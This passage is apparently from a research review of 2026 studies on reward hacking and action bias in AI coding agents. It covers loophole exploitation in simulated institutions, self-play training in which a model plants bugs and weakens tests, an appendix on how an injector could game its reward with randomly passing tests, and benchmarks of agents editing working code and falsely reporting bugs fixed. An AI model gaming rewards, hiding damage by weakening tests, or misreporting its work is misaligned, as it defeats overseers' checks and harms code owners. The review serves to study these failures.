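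The researchers then switched to a measure called F1, which combines recall with the share of the critic's points that match a human one. The critic that made thirty points would now score 0.18, and the one that made three would score 1. After long training, the model found another exploit, which was to repeat identical critiques. The reward for its critiques rose unreasonably while the reward for its final judgments fell. The researchers then told the grader to check for repetition first.

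This result shows that rewarding a model for finding problems can make it report more of them while its judgment gets worse. It doesn't prove that the model invented flaws, because some of the extra critiques may have been fair points that people had missed. It also doesn't show that the model intended to mislead anyone.

### Loopholes in simulated institutions

The experiments so far involve a single answer or critique. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, asked whether training could lead models to exploit the rules of whole institutions. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated institutions. Of these, 32 reconstruct real regulations as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain loopholes that the researchers planted, and the last 20 move the same loopholes into invented worlds, such as a magical academy.

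The model reads the rules, its role and the scoring scheme, then writes a plan to earn a high score. It can't see the simulator's list of actions or the formulas behind their effects. A second language model translates the plan into actions, estimates the consequences and adds up the points. The main experiment used six plans per round for ten rounds.

A plan that breaks a rule gets a training reward of 0. A valid plan gets 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more depending on its rank among the valid plans in that round. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system writes a new rule against it and shows it to the model in the next round, so the model has to keep looking for new exploits.

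On the real regulations, the trained model's plans included 61.25 percent of the loopholes that authorities later closed. The same model without this training reached 53.75 percent with the same number of plans, so most of the ability was there before training, which added 7.5 percentage points. The loopholes come from public records, so descriptions of them may have been in the model's original training data.

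Liu and colleagues call one of the ten types of planted loophole a "state-transition exploit", in which "actors manufacture problems in order to resolve them". Their examples include a hospital that is rewarded for discharging patients, sends them home too early and soon readmits them. Another is a poverty programme that counts the people it lifts out of poverty, which can lead to people being helped and falling back into poverty repeatedly. In both cases, the organisation only partly solves a problem and gets credit for solving it again when it returns.

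The paper gives no separate results for manufactured problems. The 20 institutions with planted loopholes contain 26 instances of the ten types, so an even spread would mean only two or three instances of this type, plus their counterparts in the invented worlds. The headline figure of 61.25 percent comes from the real regulations, so it doesn't cover any of these instances.

Across all types of planted loophole, training on the institutions themselves gave no clear advantage, as these percentages of loopholes found show.

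| Method | Real regulations | Planted loopholes | Invented worlds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Many plans from the untrained model | 53.75 | 44.15 | 60.60 |
| Evolutionary search, without training | 53.44 | 52.39 | 59.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25 | 51.95 | 52.10 |

Models trained on the real regulations did better on the other two sets than models trained on those sets directly, by more than 15 points for the best saved copy. This suggests that skill at finding loopholes carries over from one institution to another. The result doesn't show how readily a model finds the trick of creating a problem and then solving it.

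Larger penalties did little to stop the models from searching for loopholes. Liu and colleagues multiplied every negative item in the scoring schemes by up to 20. The models took longer to find their first loophole but ended up finding about as many. Two features of the experiment probably contributed. The penalties applied to bad outcomes, such as a suspended account, so a plan that exploited a loophole without getting the account suspended avoided the penalty, however large. The training reward also depended mainly on rank, so once a penalty had pushed a plan to the bottom of its group, a larger one couldn't push it lower. The result therefore doesn't show that a ticket agent would ignore a penalty for each bug it introduced. Such a penalty would have to apply to the breakage and be subtracted in full from the reward.

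Asking the model to check its own plans didn't solve the problem either, because it flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes as exploitative, on average. It did best when a plan contained explicit legal or ethical language, and it tended to miss plans that relied on ambiguous procedures. Models often refused when the researchers told them outright to hack the system, but almost never when the task was to earn a high score. The instructions for an agent that looks for profitable tickets would be much more like the request for a high score.

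Liu and colleagues ran five of the institutions for 100 rounds instead of ten. Scores mostly peaked early, but the number of distinct loopholes kept growing, and later plans often complied with the text of a new rule while keeping the exploit it was meant to stop. Similarly, an agent barred from closing and reopening the same ticket might open a new one with a different title.

All these models only wrote plans, without carrying them out. A second model determined what each plan would achieve, and human checkers agreed with its interpretation of the actions in about 90 percent of their judgments. A model can propose discharging hospital patients early in one sentence, but to earn a reward by planting a bug, an agent would have to damage working code, keep track of the damage, and later repair it in a way that earns the reward. The models were also told to get a high score and given a list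 of what earned points, so the experiment tests whether a model can work out a high-scoring strategy when it knows the scoring rules. It doesn't measure how often an agent would start manufacturing problems during ordinary work.

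## Training experiments in which a model is paid to plant bugs

Developers sometimes want a model to manufacture problems, because coding agents need problems to train on. A training task consists of a fault, an account of what the code should do, and tests that show whether a repair works. People are slow to write such tasks, but a model can make one by breaking working code, and the original code is then a known solution. The planted bug is an induced problem, but the developers asked for it, so nobody is deceived, and it damages only a copy of the code. The method is a form of self-play, in which a model sets tasks for itself or a copy of itself and learns from the results.

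Self-play directly rewards a model for breaking things, whereas rewards for self-correction encourage this only as a side effect. Self-play therefore shows what kinds of problems a model creates when it is trained to create them.

### One model in two roles

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained a single model both to plant bugs in real codebases (the injector) and to repair them (the solver), with different instructions for each role. The model receives the code and the software needed to run it, but isn't told which tests exist or how to run them.

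The injector explores the code with a command line and an editor, then submits five files.

| File | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Test script | Runs the chosen tests |
| List of test files | Names the test files that the system will restore before scoring a repair |
| Parser | Turns the raw test output into a pass or fail for each test |
| Bug patch | Breaks the code |
| Test-weakening patch | Deletes or loosens tests that would catch the bug |

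The test-weakening patch imitates how real bugs survive in code that no test covers. The reverse of the patch, which restores the tests, also serves as the solver's assignment. Suppose an online shop's code gives free delivery on orders over £50. The injector deletes that rule and its test. The solver is then shown the deleted test and asked to make the code pass it.

Before the solver starts, the system runs these checks on the five files:

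1. The listed test files must exist in the original code and include every file that the weakening patch touches.
2. The parser must work reliably.
3. Enough tests must pass on the original code.
4. The bug patch must change a minimum number of code files.
5. A minimum number of tests that passed before must now fail.
6. Some of the failing tests must pass once the weakening patch is in place, which shows that the patch hides part of the bug.
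7. Every file in the bug patch must contribute to the bug. The system restores one file at a time, and at least one failing test has to pass each time.

The fifth check rules out invented bugs. The seventh prevents an injector that has to change three files from breaking only one and making pointless edits to the other two.

The system also erases the version history, because the solver could otherwise look up the original code. When the solver submits a repair, the system restores the original versions of the listed test files before running the tests, so the solver gains nothing by editing those files. If the repair fails, the system can give the resulting code back to the solver as a new task. The bugs in these new tasks, called "higher-order" bugs, include the model's own genuine mistakes.

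### What the injector earns

The solver earns +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The injector's reward depends on the solve rate $s$, the share of repair attempts that succeed, typically out of eight:

$$r_{\text{inject}} = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the bug fails a check} \\ -\alpha & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \\ 1 - (1+\alpha)s & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Wei and colleagues set α to 0.8, which gives the following rewards.

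| Result | Injector's reward | Solver's average reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bug fails a check | −1 | No attempts |
| 0 of 8 repairs succeed | −0.8 | −1 |
| 1 of 8 | 0.775 | −0.75 |
| 4 of 8 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 7 of 8 | −0.575 | 0.75 |
| 8 of 8 | −0.8 | 1 |

The ticket agent gains most by planting bugs that it is sure to repair. In this experiment, the injector gets a reward of −0.8 for such a bug, and the reward for repairing it is credited to the solver's attempts. Training therefore doesn't reward the model for planting bugs it is sure to repair, even though it plays both roles.

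The injector can't simply aim for one success in eight, because it controls only how hard the bug is. If each repair succeeds with probability $p$, the injector's expected reward is

$$R(p) = 1 - 1.8p - 1.8(1-p)^8$$

The last term accounts for the chance that all eight attempts fail. If the solver can repair a bug one time in twenty, all eight attempts fail 66 percent of the time, and the average reward is −0.28. The average reward is highest, at 0.37, when the solver can repair the bug about 26 percent of the time. Wei and colleagues give the best rate as around 20 percent.

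If the injector received the same reward for every valid bug, training would not favor instructive ones, and it could simply repeat the easiest edit that passes the checks. If the reward kept rising with difficulty, bugs that no solver can repair would earn the most. For example, the injector could delete a table of 10,000 measurements that a test verifies only by a checksum. The bug would be real and easy to reproduce, but no solver could restore the numbers.

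Designers of self-play systems know about this second danger. *CompassPlay* (2026) describes a common reward of 1 − $s$ that applies only when some attempts succeed and others fail. *Skill Self-Play* (2026) warns that rewarding difficulty often leads the task-setter to produce ill-posed or unsolvable tasks, so it rewards only tasks that pass a quality filter.

### What the training achieved

The model improved by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 real, human-checked software issues, and by 7.8 points on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, it outperformed a version that learned from human-curated issues and tests. Training the model only to plant bugs lowered its benchmark scores. A model trained only to repair bugs saved from earlier runs did worse than one trained to do both.

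The injector's instructions mattered more than the details of its reward. When told only to introduce bugs, the injector tended to make one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0, and the solver learned least from these. Telling the injector to remove large pieces of code worked better. The best instructions also had it undo past improvements from the project's history, which brought back real bugs that programmers had fixed.

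By contrast, including the solve rate in the reward added little. Wei and colleagues tried a reward of +1 for any bug that passed the checks and −1 for any that didn't, and the results were only slightly worse. They suspect that the injector learns little about what makes a bug hard from a single noisy number. Rewarding validity alone therefore didn't cause the predicted failure in these runs, which lasted 150 training steps. The instructions and the checks already required fairly substantial bugs, so the choice of reward may have mattered less.

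In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran their own implementation of the method on a different model, starting from 101 issues, and got a much smaller gain. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 27.7 to 29.1 percent, a difference about as large as the variation between evaluation runs. In a separate analysis of 63 sets of four repair attempts, all four failed in 47 sets and all four succeeded in 3. The solver learns nothing from a set in which every attempt gets the same reward, because every advantage is zero, so only the other 13 sets were useful.

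A stronger "teacher" model repaired 17 of the 47 bugs at least once, so those bugs were hard but not impossible. Nobody knows how many of the other 30 could be repaired. Liang and colleagues change the injector's reward so that it gets credit for difficulty only when there is evidence that another model can repair the bug. The injector earns a point if the solver always fails and a teacher succeeds at least half the time, or if the solver sometimes succeeds and a teacher does better. With this reward and some direct teaching, the model reached 31.7 percent.

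### How an injector could win without teaching anything

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues work out how a very capable injector could maximise its reward while the solver learned nothing useful. The simplest way is to write a test that ignores the code and passes at random a quarter of the time. About a quarter of the solver's attempts then succeed whatever it does, and the injector earns nearly the maximum reward. The problem would be invented, since no change to the code could fix it.

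Requiring tests to give the same result every time wouldn't prevent this. A test can calculate a number from the text of the code and pass or fail based on that number. The same code then always gets the same result, but two different repairs get unrelated results. The test can also include a check that always passes the original code. Self-play SWE-RL blocks the simplest version by accepting only test files from the original codebase, but the injector still writes the parser and might be able to hide the same trick there.

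An injector that can't modify the tests could put the random failure in the program itself and scramble the whole codebase so that the solver can't find it. The solver's best response would be to change nothing, since an edit could only make the program worse.

The injector can also keep its reward without any trickery with tests, by planting only one kind of bug and adjusting the number per task to maintain the right difficulty. Suppose the solver repairs that kind of bug 75 percent of the time. Putting five in one task lowers the solve rate to about 24 percent. When the solver improves to 90 percent, putting in thirteen brings the rate back to about 25 percent. Every bug is real, but the solver practises only one skill.

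Wei and colleagues therefore recommend basing the bugs on large and varied collections of real code, and keeping the injector close to its original instructions. In effect, they advise against letting the injector become too good at earning its reward. Their experiment provides little evidence about longer runs, because training became unstable and the model began to produce gibberish.

Longer runs in mathematics have gone wrong in a related way. In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to set and solve problems in formal theorem proving. According to the paper, such training stalls because the problem-setter learns to collect reward with artificially complex problems that don't help the solver. To counter this, they gave the model a third role, the Guide, in which it scores each problem for how natural it is and how relevant it is to theorems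 the model hasn't yet proved.

In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) found that planted bugs became less useful even though they were real and solvable. Their model turned correct programs into buggy ones and repaired them. It got better at repairing realistic bugs at first, but later got worse, especially on bugs that people had written or edited. Tests can confirm that an edit breaks a program, but not that anyone would make that mistake.

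Choi and colleagues corrected this with 900 reference bugs, some from people and some from models that had failed at ordinary programming tasks. Mixing these into the solver's training raised the average repair rate only from 29.1 to 29.5 percent. Extra reward for planting bugs that resembled them raised it to 30.9 percent, and the two methods together raised it to 36.1 percent. A small set of real bugs thus helped keep the planted ones useful, as the project histories did for Self-play SWE-RL.

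### Checking tasks that a model sets itself

Self-play SWE-RL adapted its reward from *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), in which a model learned from small programming puzzles it wrote itself. The model writes a program and an input, and Python runs them to get the output. The solver must then work out a missing piece, such as the output or an input that would produce it. The task-setter earns 1 − $s$, where $s$ is the fraction of the solver's attempts that succeed, or 0 if all or none succeed. It loses points for malformed tasks.

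Since Python calculates the output, the task-setter can't attach a wrong answer to a puzzle. The program must also run without errors, avoid a list of risky software packages, and give the same output twice. The last check takes little compute but misses some programs whose output varies. A program that prints heads or tails at random will pass it half the time. A program that gives a different output in one run out of a hundred will pass 98 percent of the time, though its usual output is then nearly always the right answer.

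Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, had no such calculator, because their model wrote mathematics questions in ordinary language. A second copy of the model answers each question ten times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. If a share $\hat{p}$ of the answers agree with it, the question earns

$$r = 1 - 2\,|\hat{p} - 0.5|$$

less a penalty for resembling other questions. Five matching answers out of ten earn 1 point, seven earn 0.6, and ten earn nothing. The solver trains only on questions with three to seven matching answers.

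This filter removes questions whose answers vary widely, often a sign that the question makes no sense. But it can't distinguish a hard question from one with two readings. Suppose a question asks how many whole numbers lie "between 1 and 10" and doesn't say whether to count the ends. If half the answers include the ends and half don't, the question earns the full point and enters the training set.

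Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions after each round and checked the majority answers against those of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The share that were correct fell from 79 percent to 69 and then 63 percent, so by the third round the system was rewarding the solver for a wrong answer on more than a third of the questions. The questions were also getting harder, so the figures don't show how many were ill-posed. Removing the filter lowered the model's average score by 1.7 points in mathematics and 4.5 points in general reasoning. Even with the filter, the mathematics score peaked at 49.1 percent after three rounds and fell to 46.5 percent in the fourth.

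Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested validity checks more directly in *Survive or Collapse*. They trained a small model in a loop like Absolute Zero's, with and without the rule that a program must run and give the same output twice. Before training, the model correctly predicted the output of 14 percent of test programs. With the rule, it reached 67 to 71 percent, even when the solver was rewarded only for agreeing with its other answers. Without the rule, accuracy fell below 1 percent under all four combinations of rewards they tried.

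Rewarding only true answers didn't prevent the model's collapse, because the training set filled up with programs that had no stable answer. Their output depended on things like the order in which Python stored items. In a toy language whose programs always return one definite whole number, solvers rewarded for true answers didn't collapse even without the rule. This suggests that the invalid tasks caused the collapse in Python.

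Pu and colleagues also let some of the failed programs through, in runs where neither role's reward used the true answer. Accuracy was 67 percent with a strict rule and 65 percent when they let a fifth of the failed programs through, but 0.4 percent when they let two fifths through. The safe level is uncertain. Letting 5 percent through from the start did almost no harm, but doing so after 150 strict steps left accuracy at 48 percent by step 500, compared with 69 percent for the strict run. These results are hard to reconcile and may partly reflect chance differences between runs.

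### Would the model plant bugs later?

A model trained to plant bugs might also sabotage code in ordinary use, but none of the papers cited here measures whether this happens. Wei and colleagues warn in their impact statement that people could misuse the ability to plant bugs and weaken tests, which is a different danger from a model planting bugs without being asked.

There are reasons to expect little effect. The injector plants bugs because it is instructed to, and the solver, which has different instructions, loses a point whenever a test fails. The trained model also got better at repairing real issues, which would be surprising if it often broke things while doing so. Still, benchmark tests cover only part of a program, and they don't reward a model for repairing bugs it planted.

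The stronger worry is that the injector learns to find code it can break, remove the tests that would reveal the damage, and leave no hint of what it did. A ticket scheme that rewards repairs can reinforce planting bugs only if the agent sometimes plants one, and an agent trained this way might do so more often. Zhao and colleagues report that one of their models occasionally produced reasoning they found concerning, and they call for safety-aware training. That reasoning didn't involve planted bugs, so it is very weak evidence here.

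A fairly simple experiment could test whether training a model to plant bugs makes it more likely to damage working code when it is rewarded for repairs. Wei and colleagues have already trained models that only planted bugs, only repaired them, or did both. Researchers could give these models and the original model the same working codebase and a reward for each repair, then count the new bugs and weakened tests. If the models that had planted bugs did more damage than the one that had only repaired them, their practice in planting bugs would be the likely cause.

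Training as a solver could also encourage action bias, because every task contains a bug and the solver always loses a point for leaving the code alone.

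## Benchmarks of coding agents with little or nothing to fix

Researchers can test coding agents for action bias by giving them a bug report about code that already works. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues did this in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) with FixedBench, a set of 200 tasks. They took issues from SWE-bench Verified, applied the fix that the project's programmers had made, and gave each agent the original report as though the bug were still there. Such stale reports are common. The paper cites a study in which duplicates made up as much as 49 percent of bug reports.

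The right response was abstention, which meant leaving the code unchanged, though agents could add tests or edit comments without penalty. The main version of the task was also fairly easy, since the agent could run the program and the latest entry in the version history was the repair. Even so, the five models edited working code in 35 to 65 percent of cases.

FixedBench tests whether a coding agent will try to fix code that isn't broken when it is given a bug report. The reports came from users, so the benchmark doesn't test whether agents invent bugs themselves.

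### One sentence of permission

Gloaguen and colleagues tried four sets of instructions with two of the models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Two of the sets include a request for a reproduction, a test or input that makes the reported problem appear. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each model correctly left the code alone.

| Instructions | What they add to the bug report | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
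| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | Nothing | 65.0 | 60.5 |
| Edit | Edit the code to address the report | 56.5 | 36.5 |
| Reproduce | Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 65.5 | 47.5 |
| Abstain or fix | Reproduce the issue; if it is absent, report that and change nothing; otherwise fix it | 80.5 | 88.5 |

GPT-5.4 mini did worse when told to edit, which isn't surprising, but it also did worse when told to reproduce the bug first, probably because of the wording. After the reproduction, the instructions told the agent to fix the issue and "verify the reproduction now fails", which makes no sense if the bug never appeared. An agent that followed them to the end had to fix something. The last set of instructions adds a sentence for when the bug doesn't appear, and with it GPT-5.4 mini abstained 41 points more often than with the instructions to reproduce and fix.

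Nothing else the researchers tried helped as much. Raising GPT-5.4 mini's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased correct abstention only from 61.5 to 65.8 percent, which is within the margin of error. Adding a test that passed because the bug was gone brought the two models to 72.7 and 70.0 percent under the plain instructions. When the researchers removed the version history and left the agents to install the required software themselves, the rates under the plain instructions fell to 50.0 and 52.5 percent, but permission to abstain raised them to 72.9 and 85.0 percent.

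The permission also didn't make the agents fix fewer real bugs. On the original, unrepaired code, Sonnet 4.6 fixed 72.5 percent of the bugs with it and 72.0 percent without it. GPT-5.4 mini fixed 65.5 percent with it and 60.8 percent without it.

### Bugs that are only half fixed

The permission did hurt performance when an earlier attempt to fix the bug had failed. For 150 tasks, Gloaguen and colleagues applied a weaker model's faulty repair, so the bug still needed fixing and abstaining was wrong. The figures are again percentages of tasks.

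| | Sonnet 4.6, plain | Sonnet 4.6, abstain or fix | GPT-5.4 mini, plain | GPT-5.4 mini, abstain or fix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongly left the code alone | 70.7 | 81.3 | 77.3 | 93.6 |
| Repaired the bug | 8.7 | 6.0 | 5.3 | 2.9 |

Under the plain instructions, both models left half-repaired code alone more often than fully repaired code. The comparison is rough because the two sets of tasks differ, but it gives no sign that the agents could distinguish a finished repair from an unfinished one. The faulty repairs seem to have misled them. On the same tasks without those repairs, Sonnet 4.6 fixed 27.3 percent of the bugs and GPT-5.4 mini fixed 24.4 percent.

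For GPT-5.4 mini, permission to abstain prevents 28 needless edits in every 100 stale reports. It also leads the agent to leave the code unchanged in about 16 more of every 100 reports of half-fixed bugs, but only two or three of those would have ended in a working repair. The permission is well worth giving by these counts, but they don't include the effect of false reports. When the agent leaves a half-fixed bug alone, it also reports that the bug is gone, so someone may close the ticket while the bug remains. If the agent earned a point for that report and another when the user complained again, it would gain from a problem it had left in place.

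### What the agents did before they edited

To see why agents edit working code, Gloaguen and colleagues read 50 records of Sonnet 4.6 runs and defined ten kinds of behaviour. GPT-5.4 then labelled the records of the other runs. In a check against human labels, 80.5 percent of the behaviours it marked were correct, and it found 75 percent of those present, so the percentages below, which come from the runs with plain instructions, are approximate.

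| Behaviour | Runs that abstained | Runs that edited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checked the version history | 63.8 | 31.4 |
| Reproduced the issue before any edit | 49.2 | 30.0 |
| Stated that the bug was already fixed | 90.8 | 25.7 |
| Added a test | 69.2 | 41.4 |

In roughly three quarters of the runs with needless edits, the agent never acknowledged that the bug was gone, so it may just not have looked carefully enough. In the rest, it acknowledged that the bug was gone but edited the code anyway, which is much better evidence of action bias.

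A second estimate comes from the runs in which Sonnet 4.6 was told to reproduce the bug and fix it. It recognised that the bug was gone in 79.5 percent of these runs but abstained from editing in only 65.5 percent, so in at least 14 percent it recognised that there was nothing to fix and edited anyway. When it had permission to abstain, it recognised that the bug was gone about as often, in 81.0 percent of runs, and abstained in 80.5 percent.

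In 87 percent of the runs with needless edits, the agent fixed a similar issue that the report hadn't described. In 47 percent of those runs, at least one edit didn't change what the program did, though GPT-5.4 applied this label more freely than people did. Any change to working code counted as a failure, so the headline rates include harmless edits and perhaps some useful ones.

Needless edits can do damage. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) examined projects with an outdated file of instructions for agents. In 20 of 80 runs, OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to match the file, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed. Adding one sentence to the set-up eliminated the rewriting, and Anthropic's Claude Code never did it. Codex CLI was following written instructions, so this isn't a case of manufacturing problems. But in a company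 that rewards closed tickets, the damage would lead to new tickets for real bugs.

### A smaller test with higher rates

*Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) also tested models on already-fixed bugs and found even more needless edits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick attempted ten such tasks, five times each, and submitted changes in 60 to 90 percent of runs. Most of these models are older than those in FixedBench.

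Much of the difference probably comes from what counts as an edit. Mehta counted any submission that wasn't empty, so an agent failed even if it only added a test to confirm the repair. Gloaguen and colleagues ignored added tests, and Sonnet 4.6 added one in 69.2 percent of the runs in which it correctly abstained. If those runs counted as edits, its abstention rate would fall from 65 percent to about 20 percent, and its rate of needless edits would rise to about 80 percent, well within Mehta's range. This assumes that the agent left the tests in its submission.

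Mehta also used a minimal program to connect the models to the code, while most of the FixedBench models ran in their developers' own coding tools. A run that reached its step limit without submitting anything counted as neither an edit nor a proper abstention. With only ten tasks, a few unusual ones could shift the rates considerably.

GPT-5's results suggest that the models were not simply editing blindly. On 50 ordinary tasks with real bugs, GPT-5 submitted a change in all 250 runs, although only 44 percent of its changes worked. When the bug was already fixed, it submitted nothing in 40 percent of runs. It could hardly have told the two cases apart, even some of the time, without examining the code.

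### Newer models asked to review correct work

The problem seems to persist in newer models. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, tested three Anthropic models, including Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1, on pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code). Most of the pull requests contained planted defects, but five were correct. Each model reviewed each correct one five times, with instructions to fix any problems the change had introduced and to keep its own edits minimal.

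| Model | Left the code alone | Edited the code | Deleted the new feature | Average lines changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 | 9 | 16 | 0 | 7.8 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 21.6 |

This is closer to an invented problem than anything in FixedBench, because no user had reported a fault and the agent had to decide for itself that something was wrong before fixing it. The most capable model also made the largest changes. On the pull requests with real defects, Fable 5.1 deleted a newly added feature in 44 of 125 runs, which removed the defect along with the code that people wanted.

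However, the test made restraint difficult because the agents couldn't compile the code or run its tests, and the instruction to fix any problems suggested that there were some. Wynter labelled all the edits unnecessary, but a project's maintainers might have welcomed a few of them. The study also covered only five pull requests, and it was evaluating a code checker that Wynter's company sells.

When the agents received that checker's findings instead, they made no edits in any of 75 runs on the correct pull requests. The comparison isn't quite fair to the unaided agents, which had to review the whole change, while these agents were told to fix the checker's findings, and there were none. Wynter acknowledges that this difference in instructions could account for the result.

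Using a separate AI reviewer didn't help. GitHub's Copilot commented on the pull requests even though they were already correct, and Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5 then each edited the code in 12 of 15 runs. Separating the reviewer from the fixer does little good if the reviewer always suggests a change and the fixer always acts on it.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested whether giving eight models, including two versions of GPT-5.6, a formal way to hand work over to a person would make them stop at the right time. When something outside the agent's control blocked the work, such as a folder it had no permission to change, the hand-over tool cut the share of runs that reached a limit on steps or on repeated text-only replies from 34.0 to 6.7 percent. When the reported bug was already absent, the tool raised the share of correct responses by only 0.7 percentage points,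 which wasn't significant. The tool's instructions were about infrastructure problems, so the agents had little reason to connect it with a missing bug, whereas the instructions that worked in FixedBench described exactly the situation the agent was in.

### Reviewers that reject correct code

The same problem arises when a model only has to judge code. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, collected more than 700 small programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution. They asked five models to judge, without running the code, whether each solution met its written requirement. In some versions, the model also had to explain its answer, or explain it and then correct any solution it rejected.

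These extra requests made GPT-4o reject far more correct solutions. On one set of tasks, it rejected 26.2 percent of them when it only had to answer yes or no, 58.5 percent when it also had to explain its answer, and 73.2 percent when it had to explain and correct the solution. It also accepted fewer faulty solutions, but it had accepted few to begin with. On a larger set, the number of faulty solutions it accepted fell from 19 to almost none, while the number of correct ones it rejected rose from 184 to 451. It therefore rejected about 14 more correct solutions for each additional faulty one it caught.

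The prompt asked for the verdict before the explanation, so GPT-4o may have become stricter because it expected to have to justify and fix a fault, rather than because it had found one by reasoning. A company that asks one agent to find and fix bugs in the same session may therefore get more false reports, even if it offers no payment.

The size of this effect varied widely between models. On the first set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's false alarms rose only from 26.2 to 36.0 percent, while its share of missed bugs fell from 2.4 to 0.6 percent. Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations for false alarms across the five models. Nearly half cited a general logic error, often without an example that would show it. Another 14 percent cited a requirement that the task had never stated. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so the models mostly reported faults that didn't exist and only occasionally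 exaggerated real but minor ones.

A benchmark can measure false alarms like these only if it includes sound code. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested reviewers built on newer models with 174 pull requests, but every one contained a known defect. The best systems found about a third of the defects. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1 percent, even though the AI judges rated 78 percent of its comments useful. An earlier version from the same group, *CR-Bench* (2026), found that reviewers told to look for every hidden issue could bury the real ones under spurious findings.

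Asking more agents for an opinion is a weak check on invented bugs. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including some instructed to argue against the claim, all agreed that OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had a particular security flaw. A single practical test showed that the flaw didn't exist.

### Real bugs that maintainers don't fix

Real software usually does have something to fix, and an agent that looks hard enough will find it. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents find the bugs that a project's maintainers care about. It covers 2,457 bugs that were present in 20 projects on 1 January 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Agents searched the code as it stood on that date, without seeing the later fixes.

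In the main experiment, the researchers split the projects into 740 parts for the agents to search one at a time. No single run over all 20 projects found more than 20.8 percent of the listed bugs this way, and no more than 8.1 percent of any such run's findings matched one. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-5.6 Sol from low to high increased its findings from 3,903 to 8,285. The share of listed bugs it found rose from 11.4 to 20.8 percent, but the share of its findings that matched a listed bug fell from 7.5 to 6.7 percent.

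The number of reports also depended heavily on how the researchers set up the search. When Claude Sonnet 5 searched each project in a single session with a basic prompt, it reported 86 bugs, of which 17.4 percent matched the list. When it searched the 740 parts separately, it reported 3,472 bugs, of which 5.8 percent matched. Paying per report could therefore greatly increase an agent's output without any change to the model, because its owner would run it more often.

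Most of the findings were real. Paina and colleagues took 100 findings from each of nine models and gave them to a panel of four models, three of which were also among the nine. The panel had to demonstrate each bug on a realistic input. It reached a verdict on 861 findings and confirmed 731 of them, or 85 percent. The rate ranged from 64 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 95 percent for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol. So 5 to 36 percent of a model's findings described bugs that didn't exist, though the test doesn't show whether the model misread the code or made the bug up.

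One of the researchers also checked 180 of the findings without seeing the panel's verdicts, and confirmed 103, rejected 34 and was unsure about 43. Excluding the unsure cases, 75 percent were real, somewhat fewer than the panel's verdicts suggest.

### Ten years without a fix

Maintainers kept fixing old bugs after the 18 months ended, so a finding that isn't on the list may still matter to them. Paina and colleagues estimated how many of the old bugs maintainers would fix in ten years. They fitted three curves to the timing of 2,445 observed fixes, which became less frequent as the work went on, and extended the curves, assuming the same pace of work. The estimates ranged from 7,197 to 9,389 fixes in total.

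Agents were about equally likely to find bugs that maintainers fixed early and bugs they fixed late. If that continues, the share of findings that match a fix will grow in proportion to the number of fixes. Starting from a typical 7 percent, the estimates after ten years are

$$7\% \times \frac{7{,}197}{2{,}445} \approx 21\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 7\% \times \frac{9{,}389}{2{,}445} \approx 27\%$$

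Out of 100 findings, about 85 are real, and maintainers would fix 21 to 27 of them within a decade. That leaves 58 to 64 real bugs unfixed, or 68 to 75 percent. Paina and colleagues therefore conclude that over two thirds of the valid findings would stay unfixed for at least ten years.

Extending 18 months of data to ten years is the weakest step. The three curves fit the observed period similarly well, but their predictions for the number of bugs that maintainers would ever fix range from 13,030 to 747,859. Even if maintainers fixed old bugs for the whole decade as fast as they did in the first 18 months, they would fix only about 47 of every 100 findings, leaving 45 percent of the real ones unfixed. With the original curves and the human checker's lower figure of 75 percent real findings, the unfixed share would be 64 to 72 percent. "Over two thirds" is therefore a little too precise, but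 a large share of what agents find is real and likely to go unfixed for years.

### Inflated or neglected?

A bug can stay unfixed for ten years because it hardly matters or because nobody has told the maintainers about it. Only a bug that hardly matters can be an inflated problem, and only if the agent exaggerates it. The panel's demonstrations prove that a program can go wrong on some realistic input, but they don't show how many users will ever supply that input.

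The agents' findings and the maintainers' fixes involved different kinds of bugs, in a way that fits both explanations. Wrong calculations and comparisons made up 18.5 percent of the agents' findings and 9.9 percent of the maintainers' fixes. Code that handles some supported inputs but overlooks others made up 7.7 percent of the findings and 18.0 percent of the fixes. The bugs that maintainers fixed were also more often noticeable only on a particular computer set-up or to a person looking at the output. Paina and colleagues suggest that people find bugs when software visibly fails or doesn't do what its documentation promises, while agents find errors in logic by reading the code.

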